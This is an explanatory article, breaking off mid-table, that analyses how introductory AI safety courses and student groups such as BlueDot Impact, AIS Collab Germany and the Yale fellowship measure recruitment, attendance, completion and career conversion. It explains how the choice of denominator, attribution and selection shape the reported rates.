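# Funnel and conversion metrics for introductory AI safety courses and university groups

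## What the courses and groups are, and what a funnel measures

AI safety is a small field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the field's full-time workforce at a few dozen people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Newcomers often enter through an introductory programme, usually either a free online course held in small discussion groups or a weekly reading course run by a student group at its own university. The organisers of both count the people who apply, attend, finish and later find work, and publish some of these counts as percentages.

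### Online courses

The main online provider is BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit with most of its staff in San Francisco and London. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. The team that ran a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals founded BlueDot in 2022 to work only on courses, according to BlueDot's statement at the launch. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in the first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026, though the last figure looks like a running total. BlueDot has raised $71 million, employs 20 people and plans to grow to 50 within a year. It also makes grants, some of which pay people to leave their jobs and move into the field.

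Most participants start with an overview course. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is a 25-hour course, taken over either five days or five weeks. In each of the five units, participants read and write for three hours, then join a two-hour video call with about eight peers and a facilitator. The course is free, and people who complete it receive a certificate. Longer courses, of up to 40 hours, cover technical research, governance and biosecurity.

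On its overview course page, BlueDot claims "10,000+ alumni" in one place and 12,000 people trained in another. It defines neither "alumni" nor "trained" there, so the gap may reflect a difference between people who enrolled and people who finished. It may also come from rounding or from an update to only one of the figures.

Smaller organisations run courses on the same pattern. In AI Safety Collab, a project of the European network ENAIS, local groups recruit participants and a central team handles applications, scheduling and facilitator training. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* describes an orientation week followed by four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten.

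### Student groups

An AI safety student group is a university society, usually run by students. Its main offering to newcomers is the introductory fellowship, a weekly reading and discussion course of six to eight sessions. The name can mislead because elsewhere in the field a "fellowship" is a paid research post, while participants in these courses are unpaid.

Harvard's AISST is one of the better-known groups. Its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes an eight-week course that meets once a week for two hours, over lunch or dinner, in the group's office. Members with research experience lead the discussions, and participants should already know the basics of machine learning. The group has had over a hundred applicants a semester and accepted about half. It reports the same pattern for its policy course in HAIST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* (HAIST is another abbreviation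 for the group). MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* describes an equivalent course that also lasts eight weeks but sets no work outside the weekly meetings. A student can therefore finish the MIT course with much less work than BlueDot's, where reading and writing take up three of every five hours.

Groups do more than teach a course. The Harvard and MIT groups have held joint workshops where newcomers met researchers from AI companies and safety organisations. Chin and Rodskog (2026) write in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* that some groups started as informal meetings to read papers and grew into some of the field's strongest sources of recruits. They add that strong students commonly go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months, but they give no count to support this and were recruiting founders for new groups when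 they wrote it. By their count, only 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group in July 2026. Pathfinder, a programme of the nonprofit Kairos, provides organisers with mentors and pays for expenses such as computing time and pizza.

Both kinds of programme measure progression to improve the course and to persuade funders that it deserves funding. AIS Collab Germany, which runs a local course, addresses its report to organisers and instructors who want to refine the course's design, and to potential partners and funders who want to judge its impact.

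### The funnel and its terms

The usual picture of this progression comes from sales, where many people have some interest in a product, fewer read about it, and fewer still buy it. In *The funnel model*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) adapted the idea for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many AI safety groups grew out of that movement. CEA valued the model mainly as a guide to where to focus effort. For example, a shop with a smooth payment page but no visitors should work on getting visitors. In a companion document for student organisers, *A model of an EA group*, CEA described the loss of people between stages as "leakage". It advised groups to accept some leakage, because getting a few people all the way through mattered more than getting everyone to the next stage.

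For an introductory course, the funnel is the sequence of stages from first contact to full-time work, with fewer people at each stage. A person sees an advertisement, applies, is offered a place, attends, finishes the course (and perhaps a project), says they intend to work in the field, and takes a job. A cohort is everyone who takes the same round of a course, although BlueDot and the Harvard group also use the word for a single discussion group.

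A *step rate* is the share of people at one stage who reach the next. The *denominator* of any such percentage is the group that counts as 100%, which may be applicants, people with an offer, people who attended once, or people who finished. A *completion rate* is the share of a stated group who met the course's own standard for finishing. Standards differ, so two completion rates with the same denominator can describe quite different achievements. A *conversion rate* is the share of a stated group who later reach a stated outcome, such as a full-time job in AI safety. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, which is a conversion rate with graduates as the denominator. Programmes often call a paid job or paid research fellowship in the field a *placement*.

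The step rates multiply. If 𝑛₀ people apply, 𝑛₁ attend and 𝑛₂ finish, then

𝑛₂/𝑛₀ = (𝑛₁/𝑛₀) × (𝑛₂/𝑛₁),

because 𝑛₁ cancels. The same holds for any number of stages. It follows that a one-fifth improvement in any single step rate raises the final number by one fifth, wherever in the funnel it occurs, provided the other rates hold steady. Organisers cannot take that proviso for granted. A wider advertising campaign may bring in less committed applicants, and then attendance falls as applications rise.

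The formula also requires that everyone at a later stage passed through the earlier ones. Student groups often don't meet this condition. AISST invites people who already know the reading to email the group about other ways to get involved, so its membership includes people who never took the fellowship. Dividing active members by fellowship applicants would therefore not give a true step rate.

Conversion also takes time, so a person who finished last month has had little chance to find a job. If a programme observes only people who already have jobs, it will miss those who take longer and underestimate how long the path usually takes. Statisticians call this bias right truncation.

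### A local course in winter 2023

The completion rate of the AIS Collab Germany course depends heavily on the denominator. In winter 2023 the course offered weekly discussion groups in two tracks, governance and alignment, which is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It confirmed more than 95% of its 118 applicants, of whom 63 attended at least one session and 55 attended none. Thirty people finished, 15 in each track, which is about 25% of applicants or 48% of those who attended at least once.

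The first step rate is 63 out of 118, or 53%, and the second is 30 out of 63, or 48%. Their product is 30 out of 118, or 25%. An organiser could honestly report a completion rate of 48% or 25%, and a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell whether it was out of 63 or 118. The next round, in summer 2024, had fewer applicants but lost fewer of them.

| Stage | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
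| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 (53% of applicants) | 60 (72% of applicants) |
| Finished | 30 (48% of attenders, 25% of applicants) | 38 (63% of attenders, 46% of applicants) |
| Submitted a project | fewer than 5 | 2 |

Projects were optional, and almost nobody submitted one. If the organisers had required a project for completion, and people had done the same work, the winter completion rate would have been below 8% of attenders.

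Weekly attendance in the winter round started at about 90% and fell to about 40% by week eight. If these are shares of the 63 people who ever attended, roughly 57 came in the first week and 25 in the last. In that case, some of the 30 people who finished must have missed the final session. The summer figures are consistent with this, since attendance ended at around 48%, or 29 of 60 people, and 38 finished. AIS Collab Germany does not define "successful" completion, which limits comparison with courses that have a strict attendance rule.

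Organiser time per participant also depends on who is counted. The organisers estimate that they spent roughly 9 to 10 hours per successful participant. The figure is about half that per person who attended at all.

The choice of denominator affects the completion rates that the wider programme advertises. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign-ups Open* advertises a "63% completion rate" from previous rounds. ENAIS gives no denominator, but the figure matches the 38 finishers out of 60 attenders in summer 2024. Out of all 83 applicants, the rate would have been 46%. ENAIS's advertisement for winter 2026 reports 54% for "recent cohorts", again without a denominator. The lower figure could mean that more people dropped out, but ENAIS may instead have counted from an earlier stage or pooled several rounds, so the two figures are not enough to show a decline.

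Definitions can also change within a single report. For its first two rounds, AIS Collab Germany counted people as active if they had attended a session. For spring 2025, when the programme had grown to 372 applicants and 312 acceptances, it counted the 236 people with a place in a discussion group. It reported that the share of accepted people who became active had improved from 73% to 76%. The comparison does not support that claim, because having a place in a group is an easier test than attending. The first round had 55 no-shows among 118 applicants, so the change in definition could easily account for more than three points.

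### People who take another route

A funnel also assumes an order that real careers do not always follow. Agarwalla and Khandelwal (2021) argued in *The funnel or the individual* that the model suits an organisation filling a vacancy but overlooks people who leave and come back, or who act on the ideas without joining anything. They interviewed about 22 people who were considering or making a career change, and found their paths hard to fit into common stages. One interviewee had known about effective altruism for around a decade but engaged seriously only in the last part of it. For most of that time, a count at the end of a course would have recorded this person as lost. Agarwalla and Khandelwal concede that their alternative, which maps many individual paths, is noisier and less useful for deciding where to put effort.

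*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* divides the path into discovering the subject, starting to care about it, gaining skills and deciding on a job, and places university groups in the first two stages. In a reply to the piece, a mid-career grantmaker described going through the stages nearly backwards. They applied for a job advertised by a large funder, and began to study the field and took a BlueDot course only after being rejected. If they later find a job, BlueDot will be able to count a placement, even though they wanted to work in the field before taking the course.

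### Counterfactual and attribution

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same person without the course or group. Nobody can observe it directly, and *self-selection* makes it hard to estimate because people who apply to an AI safety course tend to be interested in AI safety already, so some would have entered the field anyway. *Attribution* is the rule for dividing credit among the programmes a person passed through. The shares can add up to 100% even when some of the credit goes to programmes that made no difference.

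80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles, a conversion rate of about 14%. To illustrate the counterfactual, it supposes that the courses made each of these 1,000 people around 10% more likely to join the field, which would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption chosen to be modest, and the result scales with it, so 2% would give 20 careers and 50% would give 500. The 1,000 also calls for some caution, because the same guide puts the entire field at just over a thousand people in 2025. Either the field has grown very quickly since, or the count of BlueDot alumni uses a broader definition of an AI safety role.

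The simplest way to estimate a course's counterfactual effect is to ask participants what they would have done without it. AIS Collab Germany did this, and about half of the winter respondents and a quarter of the summer respondents said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. About a quarter in each round planned to pursue or explore a career in AI safety. However, only about 18 of 63 participants answered the winter survey and about 8 of 60 answered the summer one, so the winter half is about nine people and the summer quarter is about two. People who liked the course were probably also more likely to respond.

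Funders also study these programmes by asking people already in the field what influenced them. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work and of BlueDot, surveyed people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to, partly to evaluate its own grants. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports the 2023 results. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group among the four most important influences on their careers, and 5 (2%) named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course. These percentages are not conversion rates, because the respondents had largely made it into the field and the figures don't show how many group members never did. According to the post, the funder found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that run such programmes, and the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before BlueDot's main growth. The low figure for the online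 course is therefore weak evidence about BlueDot today.

The post also includes career histories that show why attribution needs a rule. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course. He also helped to run a university effective altruism group, attended a workshop in Berkeley and took part in the MATS pilot. When the funder's staff member asked him what had mattered most, he put the university group first and did not list the course by name. Each of these programmes could truthfully count him among its successful alumni, so adding up their placements would count him several times. Existing rules for dividing the credit all rest on a judgement about which step mattered. BlueDot's grants complicate attribution even within one organisation, since an alumnus may change careers because of the course, the money, or both.

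### Steering a course and proving its effect

Step rates help organisers improve a course by showing where people drop out, though they can be poor evidence for other purposes. In winter 2023, AIS Collab Germany lost 55 people before the first session and 33 after it. This suggested that scheduling and expectations mattered at least as much as the teaching. The organisers recommended, among other things, collecting people's availability in advance and stating the time commitment more clearly. In the following round, the first step rate rose from 53% to 72%, which was a useful sign even though the organisers didn't know the cause.

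CEA's guide for student groups distinguishes lead metrics, which measure activities, from lag metrics, which measure the goal itself, such as the number of members in or planning to enter high-impact careers. Lead metrics are available early enough to act on, but they are easy to inflate. CEA warned that optimising for a measure can weaken its link with success, giving the example of a group that hands out many books to people who do not want them.

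Showing that a course had an effect requires a comparison with what similar people would have done without it. Completion and conversion rates don't provide that comparison, and selection alone can raise both. AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in summer 2024, whereas the Harvard group turns away about half, so Harvard's fellows would probably finish more often even if the two courses were taught equally well. BlueDot Impact's screening affects its job figures in a similar way. Its *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you* advises people to ask themselves before applying whether they will act on the course fully within six months. This is a sensible way to fill a small discussion group, but it also means that the people who enter are unusually likely to change jobs within six months, whatever they learn.

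## From advertisement to finished project: BlueDot's 2024 alignment courses

From June to October 2024, BlueDot ran an online course on AI alignment for people who might move into technical safety research. Participants had eight weekly sessions of reading and group discussion, then spent about 20 hours on a project of their own. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives figures for each stage from the adverts to the finished projects, and companion articles cover the round that began in March. BlueDot has since shortened its courses and moved the project into a separate course, but the figures from these two rounds are still useful because they are detailed enough to check against one another.

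Jones, who helped develop the course, wrote mainly to improve the next round and did not try to estimate the course's impact. BlueDot wanted more people with the motivation, skills and background knowledge to do good on important problems, which Jones considered very difficult to measure directly. Even with perfect information about graduates' achievements and the course's contribution to them, BlueDot would see changes slowly, because people often need further training before they have much effect on the field. He therefore used proxies, counting it as an improvement, all else equal, if BlueDot accepted more participants at the same standard, or if participants rated the readings more highly, attended more, felt they understood more, or submitted more and better projects.

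Some of these proxies mainly cover the people who stayed. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that core readings in the March round averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings, but people who had left were no longer rating them. During the June round, BlueDot Impact interviewed participants about how they used the course and what they had learned. It also invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied.

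### Advertising

BlueDot paid for adverts on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit, Blind (an anonymous forum for employees) and DEV Community (a site for software developers). The table below lists the costs Jones gives, ordered from the cheapest click to the most expensive. An impression is one showing of an advert.

| Platform | Per 1,000 impressions | Per click | Per application | Per accepted application |
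|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | £0.48 | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | none accepted |
| Twitter | £0.33 | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Blind | £5.63 | £0.58 | £804.89 | none accepted |
| LinkedIn | £7.54 | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| DEV Community | £7.77 | £9.73 | no applications | none accepted |

These costs also contain the step rates. If a campaign costs 𝑆 and brings 𝐶 clicks and 𝐴 applications, the cost per click is 𝑆/𝐶 and the cost per application is 𝑆/𝐴. Dividing the first by the second gives

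(𝑆/𝐶) ÷ (𝑆/𝐴) = 𝐴/𝐶,

which is the share of clicks that became applications. The total spend cancels, so a reader does not need to know it. On LinkedIn, £1.67 ÷ £75.83 is 0.022, so about 2.2% of clicks became applications. In the same way, £75.83 ÷ £227.59 is 0.333, so BlueDot accepted about a third of those applications.

| Platform | Impressions that led to a click | Clicks that led to an application | Applications accepted |
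|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.28% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Twitter | 0.17% | 0.15% | 40% |
| Blind | 0.97% | 0.07% | 0% |
| LinkedIn | 0.45% | 2.2% | 33% |
| DEV Community | 0.08% | 0% | – |

A click on Twitter cost about an eighth as much as one on LinkedIn, but people who clicked on LinkedIn were about 15 times as likely to apply. Although BlueDot accepted a somewhat larger share of the Twitter applicants, each accepted applicant from Twitter still cost about 50% more than one from LinkedIn. On cost per click alone, Reddit would have ranked first and LinkedIn second to last.

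BlueDot did use cost per click to compare advert designs within LinkedIn. BlueDot Impact calls it a "lossy proxy" for what it wanted, which was great people applying, but there were enough clicks to compare designs and too few applications. Adding an "Apply now" banner, for example, made clicks 14% cheaper. That saving only helps if the extra people who click are about as likely to apply as the others, which seems a safer assumption for two versions of one advert than for two different websites.

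BlueDot Impact reports that LinkedIn applicants had a higher acceptance rate than those from other sources, but the costs imply a lower rate for LinkedIn (33%) than for Twitter (40%). BlueDot may have compared LinkedIn with the other platforms combined, whose rate would be lowered by the applicants from Reddit and Blind, none of whom it accepted. There may also have been so few applicants that a handful of decisions could change which platform had the higher rate.

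The cost per application also depends on how credit is divided between sources. BlueDot's website recorded which advert had sent a visitor, and the application form asked where the person had heard of the course. If someone arrived through a LinkedIn advert but wrote that a friend had told them about the course first, BlueDot credited LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. BlueDot acknowledged that it had to choose these weights by judgement. The tracking was also imperfect, since people may see an advert and apply later through another link, or share an advert's link with friends. BlueDot found the platforms' own conversion counts even less reliable. LinkedIn left users in the European Economic Area out of its count without disclosing this, and Twitter's count did not work at all.

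Many applicants wrote only that they had come "from LinkedIn", which could mean an advert or an ordinary post. Staff disagreed about how to count them, so BlueDot Impact surveyed 125 such applicants to its AI safety and biosecurity courses. Of the 51 who replied, 47 could remember the source, and 15 of those (32%) named an advert or a post from BlueDot's own accounts. The replies suggest that attributing the whole group to adverts would have credited them with about three times as many of these applicants as they brought in. This estimate is quite uncertain because 74 people did not reply.

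BlueDot Impact's DEV campaign was too small to show whether DEV's users were willing to apply. BlueDot spent $1,000 on about 100,000 impressions and got no applications. It later calculated that it should have expected 1.2, assuming that 0.2% of impressions led to a click, 4% of clicks led to the application form, and 15% of those visits led to an application. Only about 80 people clicked, less than half the assumed rate, and at the same later rates they would have produced half an application. Getting none was therefore the most likely result even if DEV's users were as keen to apply as BlueDot had assumed. The trial did show that clicks on DEV were very expensive, which was reason enough to stop.

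In the March round, BlueDot's adverts had performed far worse. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that BlueDot accepted only 14% of applicants from LinkedIn adverts, the lowest rate for any source. A third of those it accepted dropped out, compared with 17% of participants overall, and none submitted a high-quality project. The drop-out figure is rough because so few people were accepted from these adverts. About 60% of all those accepted in that round had come through a recommendation, for example from 80,000 Hours or friends.

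The dropout rate among the March recruits is a reason not to treat the cost per accepted applicant as the cost per successful participant. When BlueDot published its June advertising analysis, the course was still running and it had no completion data by platform. If accepted applicants from LinkedIn went on to submit projects at the round's average rate of 50%, each project cost about £455 in advertising, and each high-quality project cost about £813. If they dropped out as often as the March recruits, the costs were higher. The cost per accepted applicant also depends on capacity, because the number of available facilitators had usually limited the number of places. With more facilitators, BlueDot could have accepted more of the same applicants, which would have lowered that cost.

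### Attendance

In June, 67% of participants attended session 8, the last discussion session. Jones describes this as slightly lower than the 71% in March. However, his earlier article on the March round reports 74% attendance at session 7, the last discussion session, and 54% at session 8, the first project session. Jones does not explain the 71% figure, though he may have corrected the records or changed the denominator. Depending on the March figure used, attendance fell by four points, fell by seven, or rose by 13.

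Jones suggests that the drop came from an extra week, which BlueDot had added to cover robustness, unlearning and control. A longer course gives people more time to fall behind or change jobs, so fewer will usually attend its last session, even if the sessions are just as good. But in writing about the March round, Jones thought one session more or less made little difference, because attendance had slipped only from 75% to 74% between sessions 6 and 7. At that pace, an eighth discussion session in March would have drawn about 73%. The extra week therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, unless the prospect of a longer course put people off earlier. The June round also ran through the northern summer, when many people are on holiday.

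Changes to the discussion groups can also affect attendance. As people left, some groups in the June round became very small, so BlueDot disbanded them and moved their members to other groups. Some people then had to meet at a different time, and someone whose new time clashes with work may stop attending for reasons unrelated to the teaching. Jones thought BlueDot had probably made a mistake in one case, where it gave a group little warning and no option to continue.

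Letting people switch groups, by contrast, helps them attend, because someone who cannot make Tuesday can come on Thursday. Jones's (2024) *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* records 1,052 switch requests from participants in the March round. Staff had to handle 15% of these by hand, and manual requests rose when the automatic tool broke. BlueDot's count of absences ignored make-up sessions, so someone who switched groups and attended that week could still be recorded as absent.

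Attendance rates also depend on who counts as enrolled, which could mean everyone BlueDot accepted, everyone who confirmed a place by submitting their free hours, or everyone who came to the first meeting. In March, 93% of confirmed participants attended the icebreaker session. If the 74% at the last discussion session is also a share of confirmed participants, and all of them had been at the icebreaker, then 80% of those who started attended the last discussion.

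BlueDot had also begun to remove people automatically after two missed sessions in a row. Jones reports that a bug led to some wrongful removals in March, and that he saw no clear fall in absences from the policy. If 100 people enrol, 67 attend session 8, and 15 of the others have been removed, the attendance rate is 67% with those 15 included and 79% without them. Jones does not state in his retrospectives whether removed participants stayed in the denominator.

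Finally, attendance depends on the mix of participants. In March, professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average and undergraduates 5.9. Among those who came at least once, the averages were 8.5 and 7.6. The ratios of these averages imply that about 11% of the professionals and 22% of the undergraduates never attended, so no-shows account for much of the difference. Jones thought that regular working hours might make a weekly meeting easier to keep, and that professionals who sign up for an online course may be more serious about it than the average student. Whatever the reason, attendance will probably be lower on a course that admits more undergraduates, even if the teaching is the same. BlueDot had already stopped focusing its adverts on students for similar reasons, although students were much cheaper to reach.

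Comparisons with earlier years are even weaker because BlueDot had no systematic attendance records until 2023, when it built a video-call tool that logs who joins, as BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* describes. Jones's 44% attendance figure for the last discussion session of the early 2023 alignment course is his best estimate.

### Projects

Half of the June participants submitted a project, a clear increase on earlier rounds.

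| | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last discussion session | 44% (estimate) | 74%, later given as 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submissions rated high-quality | – | 42% | 56% |
| Participants with a high-quality project | – | 15% | 28% |

The last row is the product of the two above it (0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28 and 0.36 × 0.42 = 0.15). The share of participants with a high-quality project rose by a factor of about 1.85. The two steps contributed almost equally, since the share of participants who submitted a project rose by a factor of 1.39 and the share of submissions with a high rating rose by 1.33.

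The attendance figures help to locate the improvement. In March, 36 people submitted a project for every 74 at the last discussion session, or 49%. In June it was 50 for every 67, or 75%. This is only roughly a step rate, because a few people may have submitted without attending that session, but the change is large. Fewer people reached the end of the discussions in June, and many more of those who did went on to finish something. That points to the project phase itself, where BlueDot had made several changes:

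- People stayed in the same discussion group for the project, whereas in March BlueDot had reshuffled the groups.
- A template for the project proposal helped people to start.
- Project meetings included more explicit goals and check-ins.
- A second template helped people to write up their results.
- BlueDot set clearer requirements for participants to give each other feedback.
- It published strong projects from the March round as examples.

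A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, because BlueDot introduced them all at once for everyone in the June round. One change could have produced the whole improvement, each could have contributed a little, or one could have done harm that the others outweighed. Jones writes that he is uncertain which changes mattered. The rounds also differed in their application forms, course length and participants. In March, 27% of PhD students produced a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors, so a modest change in who took part could shift the overall rate.

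Some separate evidence supports keeping groups together. Participants and facilitators complained about the March reshuffle, and one facilitator reported much higher attrition in the new groups. BlueDot Impact had hoped that people grouped by subject would help each other, but found that the moves confused participants and may have left them feeling less connected. BlueDot kept groups intact in its AI governance course that spring, and its initial analysis suggested that more people continued into the project. This is still a before-and-after comparison, though in a different course.

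BlueDot used a better test for another idea, detailed feedback on project proposals. Within the same round, it gave feedback on some proposals and not others, and found no statistically significant difference in the share of people who submitted a project, the share of submissions rated high-quality, or any of the judges' scores. The test could have missed a small effect, and the comparison is fair only if the two sets of proposals were similar to begin with. Still, the result gave BlueDot a reason not to credit feedback with the June improvement. It had no such evidence about the templates or the check-ins, though it could have tested the templates by giving one to a randomly chosen half of the groups.

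The quality ratings are harder to interpret than the submission counts. To earn a high rating, a project had to be well-communicated, novel work that BlueDot expected to be useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. In March, BlueDot's staff, contacts and some facilitators judged the projects. In June, BlueDot recruited judges through a public advert and screened them with a short test. They scored communication, relevance and research quality from 1 to 5, with research quality counting double, and each project also received an overall grade of low, moderate or high. If the new judges were a little more generous, the share of high ratings would have risen without any change in the work. The write-up template could also have raised communication scores without improving the research. Jones thought participants' writing was only slightly better than in March, and that most had gone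 from "poor" to "okay" at judging research ideas.

The sources also differ slightly on the March figure. The June retrospective says 15% of March participants had a high-quality project. The earlier article on recruitment gives 14% for applicants with the top admission grade, a "strong yes", and 12% for the rest, so the overall rate must be between 12% and 14%. Late submissions or a different denominator could explain the gap, which is small compared with the rise to 28%.

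The 17% from early 2023 is much less comparable with the 36%, because those projects were more about things like planning a career, whereas in 2024 BlueDot asked people to do research. Early 2023 was also the first time BlueDot had tried projects on the course, and it says it organised them poorly.

Some participants submitted no project for reasons other than losing interest. In March, some strong participants told BlueDot they saw no need for a project because they already did similar work in their jobs. One worked in national security and could not share what they had written. Others met their facilitator one-to-one and skipped the project meetings, which only 39% of participants were still attending by the last week. The submission rate is a reasonable guide to whether the project phase works for people who want a first piece of research, but a poorer guide to which participants will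 be useful to the field.

### Comparison with massive open online courses

One of BlueDot's co-founders says the average completion rate is about 75% for its courses and close to 80% for AI Safety Fundamentals, compared with around 20% for massive open online courses (MOOCs). MOOCs are open to anyone and usually consist of recorded lectures and exercises. Jones cites lower MOOC completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week courses and 1% to 8% for twelve-week ones. He says these figures come from a 2012 study and that newer research suggests the rates fell between 2012 and 2019.

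Some of this gap is probably real. BlueDot's participants meet the same few people each week, and most of those interviewed in the June round said learning in a group helped keep them going. Someone watching recorded lectures alone has no group to be accountable to. But the two sets of rates also have different denominators. A typical MOOC counts everyone who registers, including people who are only browsing, while BlueDot counts only people who have applied, been selected and submitted their availability.

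The table below applies the LinkedIn step rates to the June round to show roughly how much this matters, assuming that accepted applicants from LinkedIn attended and submitted projects as often as everyone else BlueDot accepted.

| Denominator | Attended session 8 | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 67% | 50% |
| Applicants | 22% | 17% |
| People who clicked on an advert | 0.5% | 0.4% |

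Registering for a MOOC takes less effort than applying to BlueDot but more than clicking on an advert, so the comparable BlueDot rate lies somewhere between the last two rows. The MOOC rates that Jones cites fall within that range, so the headline gap between 75% and 20% could come largely from using different denominators.

However, counting every applicant is too harsh on BlueDot, because the people it rejected had no chance to finish. A MOOC would have admitted them and counted those who left as drop-outs. A fair comparison would use the completion rate of either MOOC learners who could have passed BlueDot's selection or a BlueDot course with open entry, but neither figure is available.

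Completion rates also depend on what counts as finishing. BlueDot's attendance records are hard to reconcile with an average of 75%. The share of participants at the last discussion session was about 44% in the early 2023 alignment course, 62% in the October 2023 course on pandemics and 74% in March 2024. An average of 75% would need either a narrower denominator, such as people who came to the first meeting, or an easier standard than attending the last session. BlueDot used a different standard for certificates in March, when participants had to attend almost all of the discussion sessions, or attend most of them and submit a project of at least moderate quality. The completion rate for that round could be 74%, 39% or 36%, depending on whether finishing means attending the last discussion session, attending the last project session or submitting a project.

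### BlueDot's courses since 2024

By 2026, BlueDot Impact had replaced the alignment course with a shorter one, *Technical AI Safety*, which takes 30 hours over either six days or six weeks. Most of BlueDot's other listed courses run for five days or five weeks. A new job or a holiday is less likely to interrupt an intensive course, but one bad week can make a participant miss all of it. Attendance at *Technical AI Safety* would not be directly comparable with the 67% from June 2024.

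The project submission rate has no direct successor, because people who want to do a project now apply separately for BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. The sprint takes 25 hours and gives priority to graduates of the technical course but also considers others. Everyone on the sprint has chosen to do a project, so more than half of them should finish one even if the support is no better than in 2024. Someone who completes the technical course without applying for the sprint is not a dropout.

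BlueDot's newer published figures concern the start of the funnel. In April 2026, it wrote that it was rejecting more than half of the applicants to its AGI Strategy course and about 75% of those to its AI governance course. Its pages for the technical course and the project sprint give no attendance or completion rates. The posts listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) are mostly participants' projects, interviews and announcements, and none of their titles suggests a course retrospective.

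Stricter selection will raise completion rates only if applications show who is likely to finish, and there was little evidence of this in the March 2024 round. Among the people BlueDot accepted, 28% of those rated "strong yes" missed at most one session, compared with 30% of the others. Their rates of high-quality projects were also similar, at 14% and 12%. However, facilitators identified 11% of the "strong yes" group as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others. Jones suspected that the strongest applicants were often keener to enter the field but also busier, and that these two tendencies had cancelled out.

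## Do application scores predict later engagement? The Yale and LSE fellowships

Effective altruism student groups had already found it hard to tell from an application who would do well. AI safety groups adopted their introductory fellowship almost unchanged. *Introductory fellowship*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same format of weekly readings and small discussion groups. Organisers in both kinds of group must also choose between selecting applicants, as AISST does, and accepting nearly everyone.

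In January 2021, McCurdy and Woodside, organisers of the effective altruism group at Yale, published a rare test of whether fellows' interview scores predicted their later engagement. Yale had been one of the few groups to recommend selective admission, but its organisers decided to check after noticing that a couple of people who had barely got in became extremely involved. They found no correlation and withdrew the recommendation.

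### How Yale scored applicants and fellows

McCurdy's *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* lists seven criteria for interviews:

- altruism
- effectiveness, meaning a drive to do as much good as possible
- receptiveness to changing one's career or donations
- open-mindedness
- enthusiasm
- fit with the discussion format
- experience

Interviewers scored the first six from 1 to 5. They scored experience from 1 to 3, giving the most experienced applicants the lowest mark because the organisers wanted fellows who would learn something new. An applicant's interview score was the sum of these marks.

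One commenter suggested that the experience criterion could hide a real relationship between scores and later engagement, since applicants who already liked the ideas lost marks for knowing them but were likely to get involved later. The effect was probably small, because experience could change a score by only two points out of a maximum of 33.

In summer 2020, four organisers met for 3.8 hours to score 80 applications, then invited 44 people to interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. They interviewed 40, met for another hour and chose 16, of whom 15 took part. Selection took 39 to 49 hours of organisers' time in total.

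To measure engagement, McCurdy and Woodside placed each fellow on a scale, here from most to least engaged:

1. Became president of the group.
2. Joined its executive team.
3. Joined its board, attended events and discussions regularly, or became a mentor after graduating.
4. Facilitated a later fellowship or took the more advanced one.
5. Recruited many new fellows, had several one-to-one meetings outside the fellowship, attended a student summit, or asked for an introduction to the community where they were moving after graduation.
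6. Came to at least three events or meetings afterwards.
7. Came to at least one.
8. Attended the fellowship well.
9. Did not drop out.
10. Dropped out and never returned.

They ranked the fellows in each round separately, which kept the spring 2019 fellows from ranking higher just because they'd had longer to become president. Each ranking had at most 17 people and allowed ties.

The engagement scale favours people who like running a student society. Someone who finished the fellowship and went straight into relevant research would rank low, as McCurdy and Woodside acknowledge. The organisers also influenced the outcome by inviting fellows who did well in discussions to become facilitators. If the same people's opinions affected both application scores and later engagement, that should have raised the correlation, so it doesn't explain the lack of one.

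### The correlations

McCurdy and Woodside used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of people on two measures. It runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are the same. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ𝑑² / (𝑛(𝑛² − 1)),

where 𝑛 is the number of people and 𝑑 is the difference between a person's two ranks.

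The Yale group admitted about 15 people in each round. Its results were:

| Round | People interviewed | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
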